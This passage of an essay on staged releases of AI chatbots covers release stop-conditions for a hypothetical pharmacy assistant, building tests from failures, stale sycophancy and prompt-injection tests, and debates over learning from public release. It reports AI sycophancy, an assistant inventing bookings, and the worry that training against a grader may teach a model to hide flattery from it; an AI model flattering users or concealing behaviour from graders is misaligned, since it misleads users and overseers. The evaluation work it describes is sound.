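| Claude | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek | 68.3% | 60.5% |

A kind or tactful reply can count as sycophantic here, so the percentages do not measure the share of bad answers. The comparison between columns is more useful. A company that tests a model only through the developer interface could underestimate how much its own chatbot flatters people or, in DeepSeek's case, overestimate it.

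### Setting conditions before the release

OpenAI had to decide how much weight to give its testers' doubts when it already had encouraging numbers and a finished product. A company can more easily set rules for such decisions before the results arrive, by writing down the failure rates it expects, the results that will stop the release, and who has the authority to stop it.

The pharmacy could give its new assistant to 1% of customers at first and use these conditions, with invented figures, for the first 20,000 conversations:

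| Signal | Expected | Condition | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bookings | 12 | 20 or more | Everyone returns to the old version |
| Complaints about wrong answers | 40 | 60 or more | No more customers get the new version until staff have read the complaints |
| Share of thumbs-up ratings | 80% | None | A high share can't cancel another condition |

If the forecast of 12 invented bookings is right, the total has about a 2% chance of reaching 20 by accident. If the new version invents bookings twice as often as predicted, the condition has about an 82% chance of stopping it. Staff should also decide in advance how often they will check the totals, because each extra check is another chance for a false alarm.

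The table leaves out dangerous advice about medicines because the pharmacy should fix that problem before release, perhaps by sending every question about combining medicines to a pharmacist. The pharmacy earlier estimated 12 cases per 100,000 conversations, so it should expect about two in the first 20,000. If one case would be enough to stop the release, the chance of having to stop is about 91%.

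Testers' impressions need their own rule, and a short hold is a reasonable compromise. If two testers independently describe the same problem, the release waits three days while someone writes a rough test for it. Letting any single tester veto a release would give too much power to personal taste, but always putting the automated tests and A/B results ahead of testers' impressions would repeat OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o. Willison (2025) calls that mistake the "biggest miss" of the affair in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so holding every one for three days would have delayed releases by about 15 days in total.

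A small first stage limits harm mainly while the company is still unaware of a problem. Suppose that it takes $k$ reported failures to trigger a stop, and that each report arrives $L$ days after the failure. With $N$ conversations a day, a failure rate of $h$ and a share $s$ of customers on the new version, the number of failures before the stop is about

$$H \approx k + hNsL$$

If the pharmacy has 100,000 conversations a day, one in 1,000 goes wrong, reports take three days to arrive and 20 reports trigger a stop, releasing to everyone would cause about 320 failures. Releasing to 1% of customers would cause about 23, but the pharmacy would need over three weeks to detect the problem. A small stage can't reduce failures below the 20 needed to trigger a stop. It also helps little if nobody watches the right signal. OpenAI's A/B test was a small stage, and the company took its results as a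 reason to go ahead.

A company also needs a version it can return to, and that version must do well on the measure where the problem appeared. Restoring the old model may not be enough. If the pharmacy withdraws an assistant that can book calls, someone still has to honour the bookings customers have already made.

### Turning a failure into a test

A useful record of a failure includes the whole conversation, the model's version, its system prompt, any stored memories and the tool outputs. The tester can then measure how often the failure recurs. If the old model fails in one run out of five, a single good answer from the new model proves little, because the old one also answers well 80% of the time.

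The tester then varies the case. For the soggy cereal cafe, variations could include other bad business ideas, a plan to confront a relative, and a user who sounds hopeful or upset. The set also needs good ideas, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by disagreeing with everyone. The new test should also detect the problem in the version that caused the incident, or it probably measures something else.

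Users' reports can supply many such cases. For its August 2026 update, OpenAI compared models on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. This is good evidence of progress, but only on errors that people notice.

Some test cases should stay hidden from the people who train the model. When OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, it had a grader score the model's responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, welcomes the improvement but warns that training against a visible behaviour may teach a model to make it harder to notice. There is no proof that this happened to GPT-5. But if the same grader is used for both training and testing, a good score could come from an honest model or from one that has learned what the grader misses.

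For GPT-6 Astra's fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that had not supplied any training data. It also tested Astra against adaptive attackers quite different from those used in training. Withholding only individual prompts from training would have made the tests weaker, because a model can learn a type of attack from similar prompts. The older models' scores on the fixed tests need caution because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, which inevitably put those models at a disadvantage in the comparison.

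### How a collection of old failures goes stale

A set of tests built only from past incidents gets easier as developers fix the problems that caused them. OpenAI has retired two of its prompt-injection tests, which hide malicious instructions in material that the model reads, because recent models nearly always pass them. A perfect score on such a test can't show whether the next model is better or worse.

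A model can also learn to handle a familiar form of test while keeping the fault the test is meant to detect. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) asked 106 models to confirm choices such as a cat's name. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 percentage points more often with a statement ending in "right?" than when asked the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?", whereas the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. Taken alone, this result would suggest that OpenAI had eliminated sycophancy from its models.

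When Parikh then replaced "right?" with "maybe?", 103 of the 106 models agreed more often, by about 27 points on average. When users said they had already settled on Luna and asked whether it was the better choice, 105 models agreed more often than with the neutral question. The newer models seem to resist one type of question, but people can still get them to agree by sounding unsure or by stating their preference first.

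The models gave yes-or-no answers to 20 questions with no right answer, so the results don't show that anyone received harmful advice. Parikh also can't tell whether companies had trained their models on similar questions. But a fixed test could easily have missed the remaining problem. Parikh recommends drawing new wordings for each release while keeping the design the same. Replacing "right?" with "correct?" would not be enough, because the models reacted to the two words in nearly the same way. The whole test costs about a dollar per model.

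People's habits change as well. After the April update, OpenAI wrote that many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, more than it had seen a year earlier. A collection of older failures would have contained few such conversations. The pharmacy could reserve a third of its tests for recent conversations and newly found failures, and occasionally run the retired tests in case an old fault returns.

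### Learning from release, and who pays for it

OpenAI defends learning from release by arguing that no company can predict every problem, and that real use helps to reveal subtle changes in tone or style and what matters most to users. The April update partly supports this, since the public noticed within two days what the company's tests had missed. Expert predictions are also unreliable. Before Conlon and Schwardmann announced their results, 82% of 249 experts predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people who leaned in opposite directions further apart. The ordinary chatbot brought them closer together, apparently because it also gave them useful information. The more sycophantic one had no clear effect either way.

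Critics answer that a public release was not needed to discover sycophancy. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Their newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Not all of these cases resulted from the April update, which was available for only a few days. News reports can't show how many would have happened anyway, but restoring an older model does not help people whom the newer one has already harmed.

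The people harmed by a release have usually not agreed to the risk. OpenAI expected the April changes to be subtle, so it did not announce them in advance. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so a harm that affected one in a million of them would have affected about 500 people a week.

Much of this dispute concerns failures that a company could study without releasing anything. Hall and Hart studied 438 volunteers and learned that people prefer agreement, and Conlon and Schwardmann got their surprising result from 1,500 volunteers. People who join such a trial know they are taking part, and researchers can check on them afterwards. The case for learning from release is strongest for problems that remain after these trials, such as those that depend on a huge variety of users or on habits that nobody has formed yet.

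Staged release suits failures that people notice quickly, that do little harm each time and that the company can put right, such as long-winded answers, needless refusals and wrong opening hours. It works badly for harms that develop over months, such as emotional dependence, because $L$ is so long that the company may finish the release before the first clear reports arrive. A trial with volunteers and a long follow-up is better for studying these harms, and monitoring after release should continue for at least as long as they take to appear.

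A company can't wait to learn from some failures after release, because even one would be too many. Help with a biological weapon is the obvious example. Another is an agent that attacks other people's computers, which can hurt people who never chose to use it. The company has to deal with such risks as far as it can before release by using expert red teams, testing its safeguards and withholding the model if the evidence of safety is too weak. It should apply the same rule to its own staff's use of the model. Before OpenAI's staff could use GPT-6 Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted access. Monitors could also alert people with the power to stop its work.

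Giving a powerful model to a few trusted users first can reveal faults that the company missed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company began with a small group of partners in June 2026 at the request of the American government. The general release followed 13 days later. Trusted partners are unlikely to misuse a model, so the first stage is safer but can reveal little about what criminals will try.
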